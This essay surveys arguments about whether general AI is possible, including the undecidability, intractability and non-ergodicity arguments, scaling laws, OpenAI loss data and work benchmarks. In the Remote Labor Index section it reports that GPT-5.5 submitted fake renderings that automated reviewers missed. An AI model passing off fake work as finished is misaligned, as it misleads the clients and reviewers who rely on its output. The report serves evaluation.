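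A therefore has to leave the question unanswered, but anyone who trusts A can work out that G always stops. Panigrahy and Sharan prove similar results for planning and for deciding whether a path connects two points in a graph. They also extend the theorem to other properties of programs, including some that matter for safety.

Like Lucas and Penrose, they describe something that a person can do and a given machine cannot. But they stress that they don't claim to separate human reasoning from AI in general, and the theorem wouldn't support such a claim. G is a single program that is difficult only for A. A second AI system that assumes A is accurate could correctly declare G well-behaved.

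We can put a person in A's position too. Suppose that Alice never makes a false claim and that her colleagues know this. A machine in front of her will run forever if she says within the next minute that it will stop. Otherwise, it will stop when the minute is over. Alice can't say during that minute that the machine will stop, because saying so would make her claim false. Her colleagues in the next room can correctly predict that it will stop, so they can answer a question that Alice can't, although nothing is wrong with her reasoning.

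This suggests that the definition of "human-level" is too demanding. Panigrahy and Sharan defend it by analogy with chess, arguing that if a supposedly human-level system struggled with positions that most players could easily solve, it would lack some part of human cognition. That seems right for chess, where everybody faces the same position. But G refers to A, so A faces a difficulty that nobody else does. The definition also requires a system to solve everything that any person can provably solve, and no individual mathematician can do that.

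The theorem also depends on the system never making a mistake. If A sometimes wrongly declares a program well-behaved, step 3 might run for ever, so it no longer follows that G always stops. A system that gives one false answer in a billion is not accurate in the required sense, so the theorem doesn't prevent it from being both trustworthy by everyday standards and as capable as people. Panigrahy and Sharan acknowledge that looser versions of the three properties may be compatible and still useful.

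They do prove a similar limitation for systems that state probabilities. If such a system gives a program a 90% chance of stopping, the program should stop with a probability of about 90%. This requirement applies to each program separately, so it is stricter than the usual standard for weather forecasters, whose forecasts only have to be right on average over many days.

The conclusion also doesn't follow if A is accurate but not trusted. Without assuming that A is accurate, people can prove only that if A is accurate, then G always stops. Nothing prevents A from proving this too, as Putnam pointed out in reply to Lucas. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out an AI system that is accurate and matches people on every task, provided that nobody is entitled to assume it is accurate. Chalmers suggested that the brain, similarly, could be running a sound algorithm that nobody can know to be sound.

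### Learning to behave like a person

*Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, 2024) accepts for the sake of argument that human cognition is a form of computation, and therefore that a program that behaves like a person exists. The paper argues that nobody can find this program through machine learning because the problem is intractable, meaning that the time and data needed grow so fast with the complexity of the situations the program must handle that only trivially simple cases are feasible. Unlike the undecidability argument, this allows general AI to be possible in principle.

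They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who works under ideal conditions. Ingenia can collect examples of human behaviour, each of which pairs a situation with something that a person might do in it. The examples contain no errors, and Ingenia can use any learning method, including ones that nobody has invented yet. The task is to find a program A, no longer than a given limit, that satisfies

$$\Pr_{s \sim \mathcal{D}_n}\left[A(s) \in B_s\right] \geq \frac{|B_s|}{|B|} + \epsilon(n)$$

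Here s is a situation that takes up to n bits to describe, and D is the distribution that the examples come from. B is the set of all possible behaviours, and B_s contains those that people might show in s. If 10 out of 1,000 possible behaviours are human-like, a random choice will be right 1% of the time. The program has to beat this by a margin ε(n), which may shrink as situations become more complex, but not exponentially fast. Ingenia only needs to succeed with non-negligible probability.

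This looks like a very low bar. To show that it is still too high, van Rooij and colleagues use a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance. It provides examples that each consist of a string x and a single bit y, along with a promise that one of two things is true:

- **Perfect:** some efficient program of limited length always predicts y correctly from x.
- **Chance:** no program of that length predicts y noticeably better than a coin toss.

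The problem is to find out which. The two cases could hardly be more different, but Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that telling them apart is intractable. Van Rooij and colleagues then reason as follows:

1. Suppose that a fast method M could solve Ingenia's problem.
2. Give M the examples from a Perfect-vs-Chance problem, treating each x as a situation and each y as a behaviour.
3. Test the program that M produces on fresh examples. Repeat this several times and keep the best program.
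4. If the best program clearly beats a coin toss, answer "perfect". Otherwise, answer "chance".
5. This procedure would solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly, which contradicts Hirahara's result. So no such method M exists.

Like most results of this kind, the proof relies on conjectures about complexity, similar to P ≠ NP, that nearly all experts believe. Van Rooij and colleagues infer that any AI systems built in the near future will be "decoys" that seem human-like but go wrong in exponentially many situations. They add that building a mind piece by piece wouldn't help, because efficiently making the parts and efficiently combining them would be an efficient way to make the whole, which the theorem rules out.

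The weak point is step 2. Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, points out that the examples in Perfect-vs-Chance can come from any process that a computer can sample efficiently, including processes that have nothing to do with people. So the proof rules out a method that learns from arbitrary data, but Ingenia only needs one that learns from human behaviour. Such a method might well fail on Hirahara's examples, and then step 4 would give wrong answers and there would be no contradiction.

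To show that something must be wrong with the proof, Guerzhoy applies it to ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs. The mathematics stays the same if we replace situations with photographs and behaviours with labels. The proof would then show that learning to label the photographs is intractable, yet neural networks have learned to do it. It would even show that no program can learn to separate dark images from bright ones.

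He compares the mistake to one about SAT, the problem of whether some choice of "true" and "false" for the variables makes a logical formula true. No known method solves every SAT problem quickly, but a fast method exists for formulas that are lists of conditions that each mention only two variables. One has to look at a particular formula to show that it is hard, and the same goes for the particular distribution that human behaviour follows.

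Human behaviour has a lot of structure. For example, people's chess moves follow the rules of chess. A learning method can use this structure if it has a suitable "inductive bias", meaning a tendency to find some patterns more easily than others. Convolutional networks, which detect the same small patterns all over an image, have a bias that suits photographs.

Van Rooij and colleagues could reply that human behaviour is much more open-ended than labelling photographs. They argue that abilities such as language and reasoning apply to an unlimited range of situations, so a fixed problem space can't capture them. But a range can be unlimited without being arbitrary. English, for example, has infinitely many sentences, and all of them follow its grammar. Guerzhoy says that nobody has proved that human behaviour is "almost" arbitrary, though such a proof would be very interesting.

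He also considers repairing the proof by noting that people with pencil and paper can carry out complicated algorithms, perhaps including cryptographic ones whose outputs look random to anyone who sees only the examples. But learning may become much easier if the examples include the person's written steps, and the task may become unnatural if they don't. Nobody could learn to predict messages that a person has encrypted with a secret random key, and a general AI wouldn't be expected to.

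Children are another problem for the argument. If cognition is computation, as van Rooij and colleagues grant, then a child is a computing system that learns to behave like a person within a few years. Evolution has given children very good inductive biases, but the theorem was supposed to cover every learning method, including those with good biases. The remaining question is whether engineers can find biases that are good enough.

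In a later paper, Guerzhoy uses evolution to argue against claims of intractability more generally. Physical processes on Earth have produced beings with human-level language. If producing such beings is intractable, then either an exponentially unlikely event happened here or P = NP, in which case many problems that seem intractable aren't. He would rather doubt that P ≠ NP than believe in such a coincidence. The argument is a good reason to distrust sweeping claims of intractability, but it gives little indication of how long engineers would need, since evolution had billions of years.

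None of this proves that learning human-like behaviour is feasible, and Guerzhoy doesn't claim that it is. He also agrees with van Rooij and colleagues that nobody has proved that general AI is inevitable.

### Models that nobody can obtain

Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith set out their case in the book *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, first published in 2022, and defended it in their October 2026 paper. They argue that nobody can obtain the equations, parameters and starting conditions that govern the brain's behaviour, because the brain is a "complex system" that constantly interacts with a changing environment. They don't claim that this behaviour would be uncomputable if we knew the equations. They are also strict materialists, so they don't think that intelligence involves anything non-physical.

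The mathematical core of their argument is the concept of ergodicity. A process is ergodic if following one case for a very long time gives the same average as looking at all possible cases at once. If a quantity X has the values X₁, X₂, X₃ and so on at successive times, this means

$$\frac{X_1 + X_2 + \cdots + X_n}{n} \longrightarrow E[X] \quad \text{as } n \to \infty$$

where the left side is the average over time and E[X] is the average over all cases. Dice are a simple example. One die rolled a million times and a million dice rolled once will both average about 3.5.

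Landgrebe and Smith illustrate the opposite with a gamble. In each round, a coin toss determines whether a player's money is multiplied by 1.5 or by 0.6. The average of the two factors is 1.05, so the gamble seems to gain 5% per round. Here is what can happen to a player who starts with $100 and plays two rounds:

| First round | Second round | Money at the end |
|---|---|---|
| × 1.5 | × 1.5 | $225 |
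| × 1.5 | × 0.6 | $90 |
| × 0.6 | × 1.5 | $90 |
| × 0.6 | × 0.6 | $36 |

The average result is $110.25, a gain of 5% per round. But three of the four possible players have lost money. One good round and one bad round together multiply a player's money by 0.9, so over time a typical player loses about 5% per round. After 100 rounds, a few extremely lucky players bring the average over all possible players to more than $13,000, while a player with 50 good rounds and 50 bad ones has 52 cents.

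Anyone who relied on the average over all players would therefore be wrong about what happens to nearly every one of them. Landgrebe and Smith see a similar problem in machine learning. Training looks for a model f with a low average error on n past examples,

$$\hat{R}_n(f) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\left(f(x_i), y_i\right)$$

where ℓ measures how far the model's output for x_i is from the correct output y_i. Developers use this average to estimate how well the model will do on new examples. The estimate is reliable if the new examples come from the same distribution as the old ones. Landgrebe and Smith argue that this is never the case for human behaviour, because people and their surroundings keep changing in ways that depend on their history. A low error in training therefore gives "no guarantee as to future performance", and they conclude that adequate models of intelligent behaviour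 will never be achievable.

This doesn't follow, because a player's money in the gamble is non-ergodic, yet the gamble is very easy to learn. In every period and for every player, the factors 1.5 and 0.6 each come up about half the time. A program that learned this from past rounds could correctly predict the average gain, the typical loss and the probability of any particular result. It would go wrong only if it used only the amounts of money and not the rule that produces them.

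Landgrebe and Smith partly anticipate this. They write that their simple example doesn't generalise to real complex systems, which lack recurrent patterns. Their conclusion therefore depends on the absence of patterns, which non-ergodicity alone doesn't establish. Human behaviour has some patterns that a model can learn. Landgrebe and Smith themselves describe language models as computable partial models that get syntax mostly right.

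The lack of a guarantee of success also doesn't make success impossible. A doctor who has learned from past patients has no guarantee of treating the next one correctly, since diseases and medicines change. Everything people know about the world comes from a past that differs from the future, so if intelligence required a guarantee, people would not be intelligent. In his reply to van Rooij and colleagues, Guerzhoy argues that how well induction (drawing conclusions about new cases from old ones) works depends on what our universe is like, so anyone who says that it can't work here needs evidence about this universe.

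A model also doesn't have to rely only on what it learned in training. An agent can look up recent information, try something out and change its approach if it fails. This doesn't guarantee success either, but people cope with new situations in much the same way.

Some critics of Landgrebe and Smith rely on David Deutsch's version of the physical Church–Turing thesis, which implies that a universal quantum computer could simulate a brain. Landgrebe and Smith have three replies:

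- The thesis is an unproved conjecture.
- To simulate a brain, we would have to know the state of roughly 10²⁶ interacting particles, as well as what the brain exchanges with its environment.
- Even a perfect simulation of one brain would not predict an open-ended environment.

The second reply is a good reason to doubt that anyone will ever copy a brain particle by particle. The third is less convincing. If a simulation responded to its surroundings as a particular person would, it could do any intellectual work that person can do. It would not need to predict its entire environment to count as intelligent, because people don't need to either.

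Others appeal to the universal approximation theorems, which show that a large enough neural network can approximate any continuous function on a bounded domain as closely as we like. Landgrebe and Smith agree that the capacity to represent intelligent behaviour "is not the bottleneck", but object that the theorems don't show that training will find the right weights, or that intelligent behaviour is a fixed function. This makes their argument largely one about learning in Guerzhoy's classification.

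### Perfect models and good enough ones

Rapaport (2024), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, reviews Landgrebe and Smith's book and questions what they mean when they write that nobody "can" model a complex system. This could mean that no known mathematical method works, or that no method could ever work. Landgrebe and Smith intend the stronger claim, and they give the undecidability of the halting problem as an example of this kind of impossibility. Turing's proof covers every possible program, but Rapaport finds no comparable proof in the book, only a long survey of existing methods and their failures.

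In the book, Landgrebe and Smith answer that success would require a mathematical discovery more far-reaching than calculus. They cite Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg as physicists who thought such a revolution impossible. Rapaport replies that our hunter-gatherer ancestors could not have imagined calculus either. He also notes that a textbook on complex systems that Landgrebe and Smith rely on describes these systems as "algorithmic" and rejects the view that nobody will ever understand them.

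Rapaport's other main objection is that general AI may not need a perfect model of anything. Landgrebe and Smith assume that building it requires emulating the human brain and nervous system in software, accurately enough to predict their behaviour. Rapaport thinks that most AI researchers have a more modest aim, which is to give a machine abilities within the human range. The machine could work quite differently inside.

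The same goes for models of the outside world. Landgrebe and Smith argue that self-driving cars need reliability that only a mathematical proof can provide. Human drivers aren't that reliable, and Rapaport suggests that the relevant question is whether the cars have fewer serious accidents than people do. Landgrebe and Smith also mention machines that miss a pun or respond to a cry for help with a routine question, but people sometimes do both. Rapaport adds that an incomplete model may be an advantage, because an agent that tried to take everything into account would never act.

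The 2026 paper contains a possible answer, where Landgrebe and Smith write that intelligent behaviour requires the whole system to function, since even partial disturbances, such as intoxication, impair the brain. But this shows only that a brain needs its own parts, not that every intelligent system needs the same ones. A bird that loses its feathers can't fly, but aeroplanes fly without them. Rapaport quotes the computer scientist Edward Fredkin, who observed that people learned to fly without understanding feathers.

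Rapaport doesn't think language models are enough for general AI. He thinks they only seem to remember, reason and plan, and that general AI will probably have to combine statistical learning with other methods, such as programs that reason with explicit facts. But he points out that nobody has shown that the missing abilities are uncomputable.

Landgrebe and Smith would have a stronger case if they claimed only that models that learn from past data may do badly in situations that differ too much from that data, and that some differences may matter much more than others. How serious this problem is depends on the model and the task, so it has to be measured by giving models problems they haven't seen before. Landgrebe and Smith discuss this kind of evidence too, arguing that benchmark scores are misleading because test questions often leak into the training data.

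## The case for scaling and the evidence so far

Experiments can partly answer whether models that learn from past data can cope with new problems, and the people who build generative AI think the results so far support them. Performance has improved fairly predictably with computation for years, and no known theorem puts a ceiling on it below human level. If a model still lacks some ability, developers expect to add it through training or by connecting the model to an outside tool, as they did with web search and running code. The lack of a theorem is weak support by itself, since no theorem guarantees further improvement either, so the case for scaling depends mostly on the record of past improvement.

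### What developers want to scale

Scaling used to mean mainly pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict the next token. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, still considers pretraining central. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), he writes that the many other methods in modern AI are mostly "harnessing" the intelligence that comes from training a good predictor.

The usual explanation for why predicting text should lead to intelligence is that good prediction takes more than grammar. A model that has to continue "The train left at 14:40 and took 95 minutes, so it arrived at" will do better if it can add times. Agüera y Arcas, as Musser reports, suggests that language is "AGI-complete", meaning that mastering it makes a much broader range of abilities possible. Human brains seem to separate language from other abilities, since people who lose their language after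 brain damage may still do mathematics or play chess, but he finds no such clean separation in language models.

Others give more credit to the later stages of training. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic, who led an early study of scaling laws in 2020, points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that models learn to solve science problems and write code in a second stage, reinforcement learning. In this stage, they attempt many tasks, and training strengthens whatever led to success. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, instead credits pretraining with supplying knowledge, later training with giving the model access to it, and the surrounding software with letting the model apply it.

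Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, believes superintelligence is on its way. According to the Chinese report *OpenAI首席科学家称深度学习研究或于2027年前后出现「雪崩式」加速* (虎嗅网, 2026), he thinks the remaining gaps are mostly field-specific know-how, pipelines and experiments. The case for scaling has a narrow version, that more pretraining is enough for general AI, and a broad version, that pretraining, reinforcement learning, longer reasoning and agent software are enough together. An objection to the narrow version may not apply to the broad one.

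### What a scaling law predicts

The best-known scaling law comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. They trained more than 400 language models of different sizes on different amounts of text and fitted this formula to the results:

$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

N is the number of weights in the model and D is the number of tokens in its training data. L is the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts text. To calculate it, we take the probability that the model gave to each token that came next, take the negative natural logarithm, and average over all the tokens. A perfect predictor would have a loss of 0. E is the loss that would remain for an infinitely large model trained on infinite data, because nobody can fully predict what a person will write next.

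Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed the data from one of the original paper's figures and found that the published constants fitted it poorly. Their corrected fit has E = 1.817, A = 482, B = 2,085, α = 0.3478 and β = 0.3658. Here is what it predicts for two real models, Gopher and Chinchilla, and for an imaginary third one:

| Model | Weights | Training tokens | A/N^α | B/D^β | Predicted loss |
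|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 0.050 | 0.132 | 2.00 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.081 | 0.075 | 1.97 |
| Ten times Chinchilla | 700 billion | 14 trillion | 0.037 | 0.032 | 1.89 |

Training computation is roughly proportional to N times D, and Gopher and Chinchilla took about the same amount. Chinchilla has a quarter of Gopher's weights but a lower predicted loss, and it beat Gopher on most tests. The law's main practical lesson in 2022 was that Gopher was too big for the amount of text it was trained on.

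The third model would need a hundred times as much computation as Chinchilla to lower the loss by less than 0.09. The typical (geometric mean) probability of the correct next token would rise from 13.9% to 15.2%, and even an infinite model would reach only 16.2%. The returns clearly diminish, but the loss is an average over all tokens, most of which are easy or hopeless to predict, so a small change in the average may reflect a large change on the few tokens that take real understanding.

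For the same reason, the law doesn't predict which abilities a model will have. A model could lower its loss by 0.01 by learning many surnames or learning long division. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, said in November 2026 that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. The law is also only a curve fitted to past models, so it could stop working, and new training methods can change its constants.

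### OpenAI's pretraining record

In the post of November 2026, Pachocki published the losses of OpenAI's base models, meaning models that have been through pretraining only. OpenAI measured them on part of its own code that it had kept out of the training data. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists the main figures, and the middle column below converts them into probabilities:

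| Loss | Typical probability of the correct token | Pachocki's description |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 37% | GPT-3.5 |
| 0.91 | 40% | GPT-4 |
| 0.76 | 47% | A model starts to produce groundbreaking mathematics |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | 50 to 51% | He expects further "transformative capabilities" |

(These losses are lower than Chinchilla's largely because code is easier to predict than ordinary text.)

In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026), researchers at METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, fitted two straight lines to the loss data. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, which is 7.1 times faster. Going from 0.76 to 0.70 would take almost three years at the old rate and about five months at the new one. Under standard scaling laws, we would expect the fall to slow gradually.

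I wouldn't be the only reader to wonder how much weight a bend in a line through 13 models can bear.

In *gw's Shortform*, LessWrong user gw (2026) gives the most specific alternative explanation for the bend. gw thinks OpenAI struggled for two years to scale up its pretraining, and that when it solved the problem around March 2026, two years of human research and a lot of spare computing capacity took effect almost at once. If that is right, the change in loss was a one-off jump, and the steep line won't continue for long.

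The measurements have weaknesses too. Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), on the blog Don't Worry About the Vase, mentions a concern that the figures may not correct for a change in how OpenAI's models divide text into tokens. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the curve's shape is an artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that OpenAI admits to having used little test data.

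Two broad capability indexes show no matching break in 2026. According to Techkoll's Swedish report *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR researchers have suggested, only as a hypothesis, that models may differ in how much they gain from writing more tokens.

Before 2026, by contrast, the loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, although the later model could do far more. Similarly, *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3 had about the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. The research institute Epoch AI found that the best score on its capability index rose almost twice as fast after April 2024 as before, around the time reasoning models appeared.

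This record counts against the narrow claim, since much of the progress of those years came from reinforcement learning and longer reasoning. It supports the broad claim fairly well, because when one source of improvement slowed down, developers found another, and then the first picked up again. No formula predicts whether developers will always find another source.

AI may now be speeding up AI progress. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarises a METR study estimating that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR tentatively attributed most of the speed-up to AI doing AI research. Outsiders can't check this properly because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic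 redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

### Paid work and research

Loss is at best an indirect measure of general AI, so tests of actual work are useful too. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) introduced one of the most demanding. According to 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese report, the index consists of 240 real projects from freelancers on the platform Upwork, in 23 fields such as architecture, animation, audio production and data analysis. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours. An AI agent gets the client's instructions and files. Human reviewers then compare its work with the professional's and judge whether a reasonable client would accept it.

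| Date | Agent | Projects completed acceptably |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 6.3% |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 16.1% |

Fable 5 attempted only 218 of the 240 projects because US export controls interrupted the test. Even if it had failed the other 22, its score would have been 14.6%.

Part of the improvement came from better software around the models. In the July round, a second agent acted as a demanding client, opening the finished files and sending the work back until it accepted it or the budget ran out. Fable 5 also had a budget of $150 per project, while the other models had $50. The scores therefore overstate what a neural network can do in isolation. This hardly matters for the broad claim, since developers expect agent software to improve too.

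The July round also showed why the index needs human reviewers. Automated reviewers overrated GPT-5.5 almost threefold. In one modelling project, GPT-5.5 submitted fake renderings, which a reviewer could detect only by opening the 3D model and inspecting its geometry.

Models do much better on problems with a definite answer, such as the theorems they proved in 2026. They are also finishing more work without help. According to 虎嗅网, OpenAI reports that its agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks on their own in October 2026, up from 23% in March.

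AI models have done less well on tests of judgment. One task in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, which METR published in November 2026, was to design new evaluations of AI. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

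Feedback may explain the difference. A proof assistant can check every step of a model's proof, but a model halfway through developing a new evaluation has no comparable way to check whether it will be useful to METR. Reinforcement learning has the same problem because it needs some way to recognise success, which is much easier to arrange for a calculation or a computer program than for a research direction.

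Epoch AI found a similar gap when it tested models on its own staff's work. It gave six models 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two best models scored 65% on average, which would still leave colleagues with a lot to correct. Hong (2026) describes a later round with newer models in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, and none of them met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

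### Leaked questions and broken tests

All of this assumes that test scores are meaningful, and Landgrebe and Smith argue that they often aren't. Their main example is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real programming problems that AI developers used for years to advertise new models.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains why, in February 2026, the company stopped using a benchmark it had helped to create. Experienced engineers examined 138 problems that o3 couldn't solve consistently in 64 attempts, and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. Some tests required a specific function name that the instructions never mentioned, so correct solutions failed. Models had also seen some of the answers in training. Gemini 3 Flash, given only a problem's identification number, reproduced details of the problem and its official solution word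 for word.

Leaked answers inflate a model's score, while tests that reject correct solutions lower it. The 59.4% applies only to the problems that o3 had trouble with, and amounts to about 82 of the full 500, or 16%. A model that solved every sound problem without leaked knowledge might therefore score around 84%. The best published score at the time was 80.9%, which left hardly any room to measure progress.

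Landgrebe and Smith contrast this with SWE-Bench Pro, a newer and harder benchmark on which leading models initially scored about 23%. They acknowledge that some of the drop is due to the greater difficulty. But OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that scores on the public part of the benchmark rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

The new benchmark also has problems. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of its tasks are broken, and no longer recommends using it. If only about 70% of the tasks are sound, at least 10 percentage points of a model's 80.3% score must come from broken tasks, perhaps because some tests accept incomplete solutions. The rise is too large to be all noise, but the exact figure is unreliable.

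Landgrebe and Smith write that flawed benchmarks weaken the case for general intelligence without showing that it is impossible. They also predict that models will fail on fresh tests because they can't cope with sequences of tokens that are absent from their training data. Contamination explains some high scores, but in 2026 models proved theorems that nobody had proved before, and those proofs couldn't have been in their training data. This evidence goes against the prediction, at least in mathematics.

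### Chollet, LeCun and Marcus

The best-known sceptics of scaling don't rely on undecidability. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, François Chollet (2019) objects to measuring intelligence by skill, because a developer can give a system almost any skill with enough training data. He defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills. To test this, he designed ARC, a set of puzzles in which the solver sees a few coloured grids change according to a hidden rule and has to apply the rule to a new grid. Most people find the puzzles fairly easy.

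Early language models did very poorly on the puzzles in François Chollet's ARC-AGI test. GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020, and GPT-4o scored about 5% in 2024. In December 2024, o3 scored 75.7%, or 87.5% with far more computation. Chollet called this a breakthrough but not general AI, and released a harder version of the test in 2025. He suggested that general AI will have arrived when nobody can devise tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI.

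One can complain that this moves the goalposts, but I think the criterion is reasonable.

The weakness of this criterion is that it can only be met provisionally, since someone may think of a new task tomorrow. It also doesn't support the idea that generative AI is a dead end, because models have kept getting better at the tasks people have thought of.

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, thinks language is the wrong place to start. In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), he proposes systems that learn to predict the consequences of actions in the physical world. He has estimated that a four-year-old has taken in about 10¹⁵ bytes through the eyes, about 50 times the amount of text data used to train a large language model in 2024. But children born blind also grow up intelligent, so that much visual data can't be essential.

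LeCun has also argued that errors add up. If every token has an independent probability e of taking an answer off course, and the answer can never recover, the probability that n tokens are all fine is

$$P = (1 - e)^n$$

If a model gets one token in a thousand wrong and never corrects its mistakes, an answer of 1,000 tokens has a 37% chance of being right, and one of 10,000 tokens has a chance of less than one in 20,000. But models can notice a mistake and go back, or run a test and fix what failed. The machine-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis runs to about 17 million lines, which would be impossible if errors accumulated.

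Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, has argued for more than two decades that neural networks are unreliable outside the range of their training data and need to be combined with symbolic methods. In 2025 he drew attention to *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), which Landgrebe and Smith also cite. The paper tested reasoning models on puzzles such as the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one at a time, without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. The models solved the puzzle with small stacks, but their accuracy fell to zero on larger ones, even when the instructions included the algorithm.

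A stack of n discs takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 127 for seven discs and 32,767 for fifteen. Lawsen (2025) replied in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* that a model can't list that many moves within its output limit, and that models did well when asked for a program that prints them. Marcus wrote in 2025 that systems which run code vindicate his view, because code is symbolic. By then the disagreement was largely about who deserves the credit, since developers who hold the broad claim also want their models to run code.

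Chollet, LeCun and Marcus all recommend other software for ordinary computers, which the undecidability argument would rule out along with language models.

### Knowledge that nobody can write down

The computer scientist Peter Denning is more pessimistic. Taylor & Francis' *True human-level AI may be forever out of reach*, an announcement of his book *Turing's Mistake*, summarises his argument. Much of what people know is tacit, meaning they can't put it into words. A virtuoso violinist can play beautifully but can't explain to a beginner how. Computers need encoded data and instructions, so Denning concludes that they can't acquire knowledge that nobody knows how to encode.

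Denning's main historical example is Cyc, a project that began in the 1980s to write down common sense as a list of facts. After 40 years it had 25 million entries and still fell well short of what an expert needs. This is good evidence that people can't write common sense down, but neural networks don't need them to. Nobody can fully explain how to recognise a friend's face, for example, yet networks learned to recognise faces from labelled photographs. He himself expects neural networks to develop tacit knowledge of their own, which people won't understand.

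Physical skill is a harder case because there is much less data about it than there is text, but models are improving quickly there too. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) ranks systems that control robots, and two general language models now hold the top places, ahead of every system designed specifically for robots. In August 2026, the best system succeeded in at least four out of five attempts on a quarter of the tasks in five benchmarks. By November, the best system did so on 43% of the tasks. The index is the company's own, and it also finds that robots are still slow and fail at most real-world tasks. Given the recent gains, these problems look solvable.

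Denning adds that a robot could never grasp how the violinist feels. He may be right, but a machine could match people at intellectual work whether or not it feels anything.

### What researchers expect

Many AI researchers have shared the sceptics' doubts. In a survey for the *AAAI 2025 Presidential Panel on the Future of AI Research*, 76% of 475 respondents considered it unlikely or very unlikely that scaling up current approaches would lead to general AI. Some respondents may have taken "current approaches" to mean only pretraining, while others may have included reasoning models and agents. The survey also predates the results of 2026.

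Forecasts of this sort depend heavily on wording. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers in late 2023. When asked about tasks, the researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every one better and more cheaply than people by 2047. When asked about occupations, they gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to take over every one by 2116. An occupation is roughly a set of tasks, so the 69-year gap suggests that the answers weren't very well thought out. The 2047 date was also 13 years earlier than the date given in a survey the year before.

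### Has general AI already arrived?

Some researchers doubt that scaling will ever produce general AI, but others think it already has. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* discusses an early 2026 comment in *Nature* by Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks. They use a common definition of general AI as a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can. We credit other people with general intelligence because of how they talk and solve problems, without looking inside their heads, and Chen and his co-authors think we should treat machines the same way. They conclude that current language models qualify by that standard.

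Several philosophers objected in the comments on Daily Nous. Tim Maudlin pointed out that a gigantic look-up table could in principle give all the right answers without being intelligent. He thinks our knowledge that other people work roughly as we do legitimately affects what we infer from their behaviour. This objection is serious for the question of whether a machine truly understands anything, but it matters less for the question of what the machine can do. A table that answered everything correctly would be just as useful and disruptive as an intelligent machine.

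Daniel Story found an inconsistency in how Chen and his co-authors treat general intelligence. They define it by what humans can do, but when critics mention bodily skills, they call that demand anthropocentric. They rightly note that Stephen Hawking's physical limitations didn't make him less intelligent. Still, they can't measure machines against human abilities and then leave out the abilities that machines lack.

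The two sides disagree in a similar way about sample efficiency, meaning how much a system learns from each example. Chen and his co-authors argue that a chess master who took ten years to reach a certain level plays as well as one who took one. That is true of chess, but in a new job the faster learner will be better for quite some time, and a general AI is supposed to be able to take on new jobs.

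A lot of the dispute disappears once we say which definition we mean:

| Definition of general AI | Situation in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Can attempt an open-ended range of tasks, however badly | Met years ago |
| Can do almost all the cognitive tasks that people can do | Disputed, with clear gaps in judgment and reliability |
| Outperforms people at most economically valuable work | Not met, if the Remote Labor Index is any guide |
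| Learns new skills from as little data as people need | Not met by today's training methods |

Ben Goertzel, who helped to popularise the term AGI, told Musser that OpenAI's Astra did nothing he couldn't have done, though it worked faster, and that it lacked a creative spark. By the second definition, the first remark could count in Astra's favour, since few people can do everything Goertzel can.

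### What the record can test

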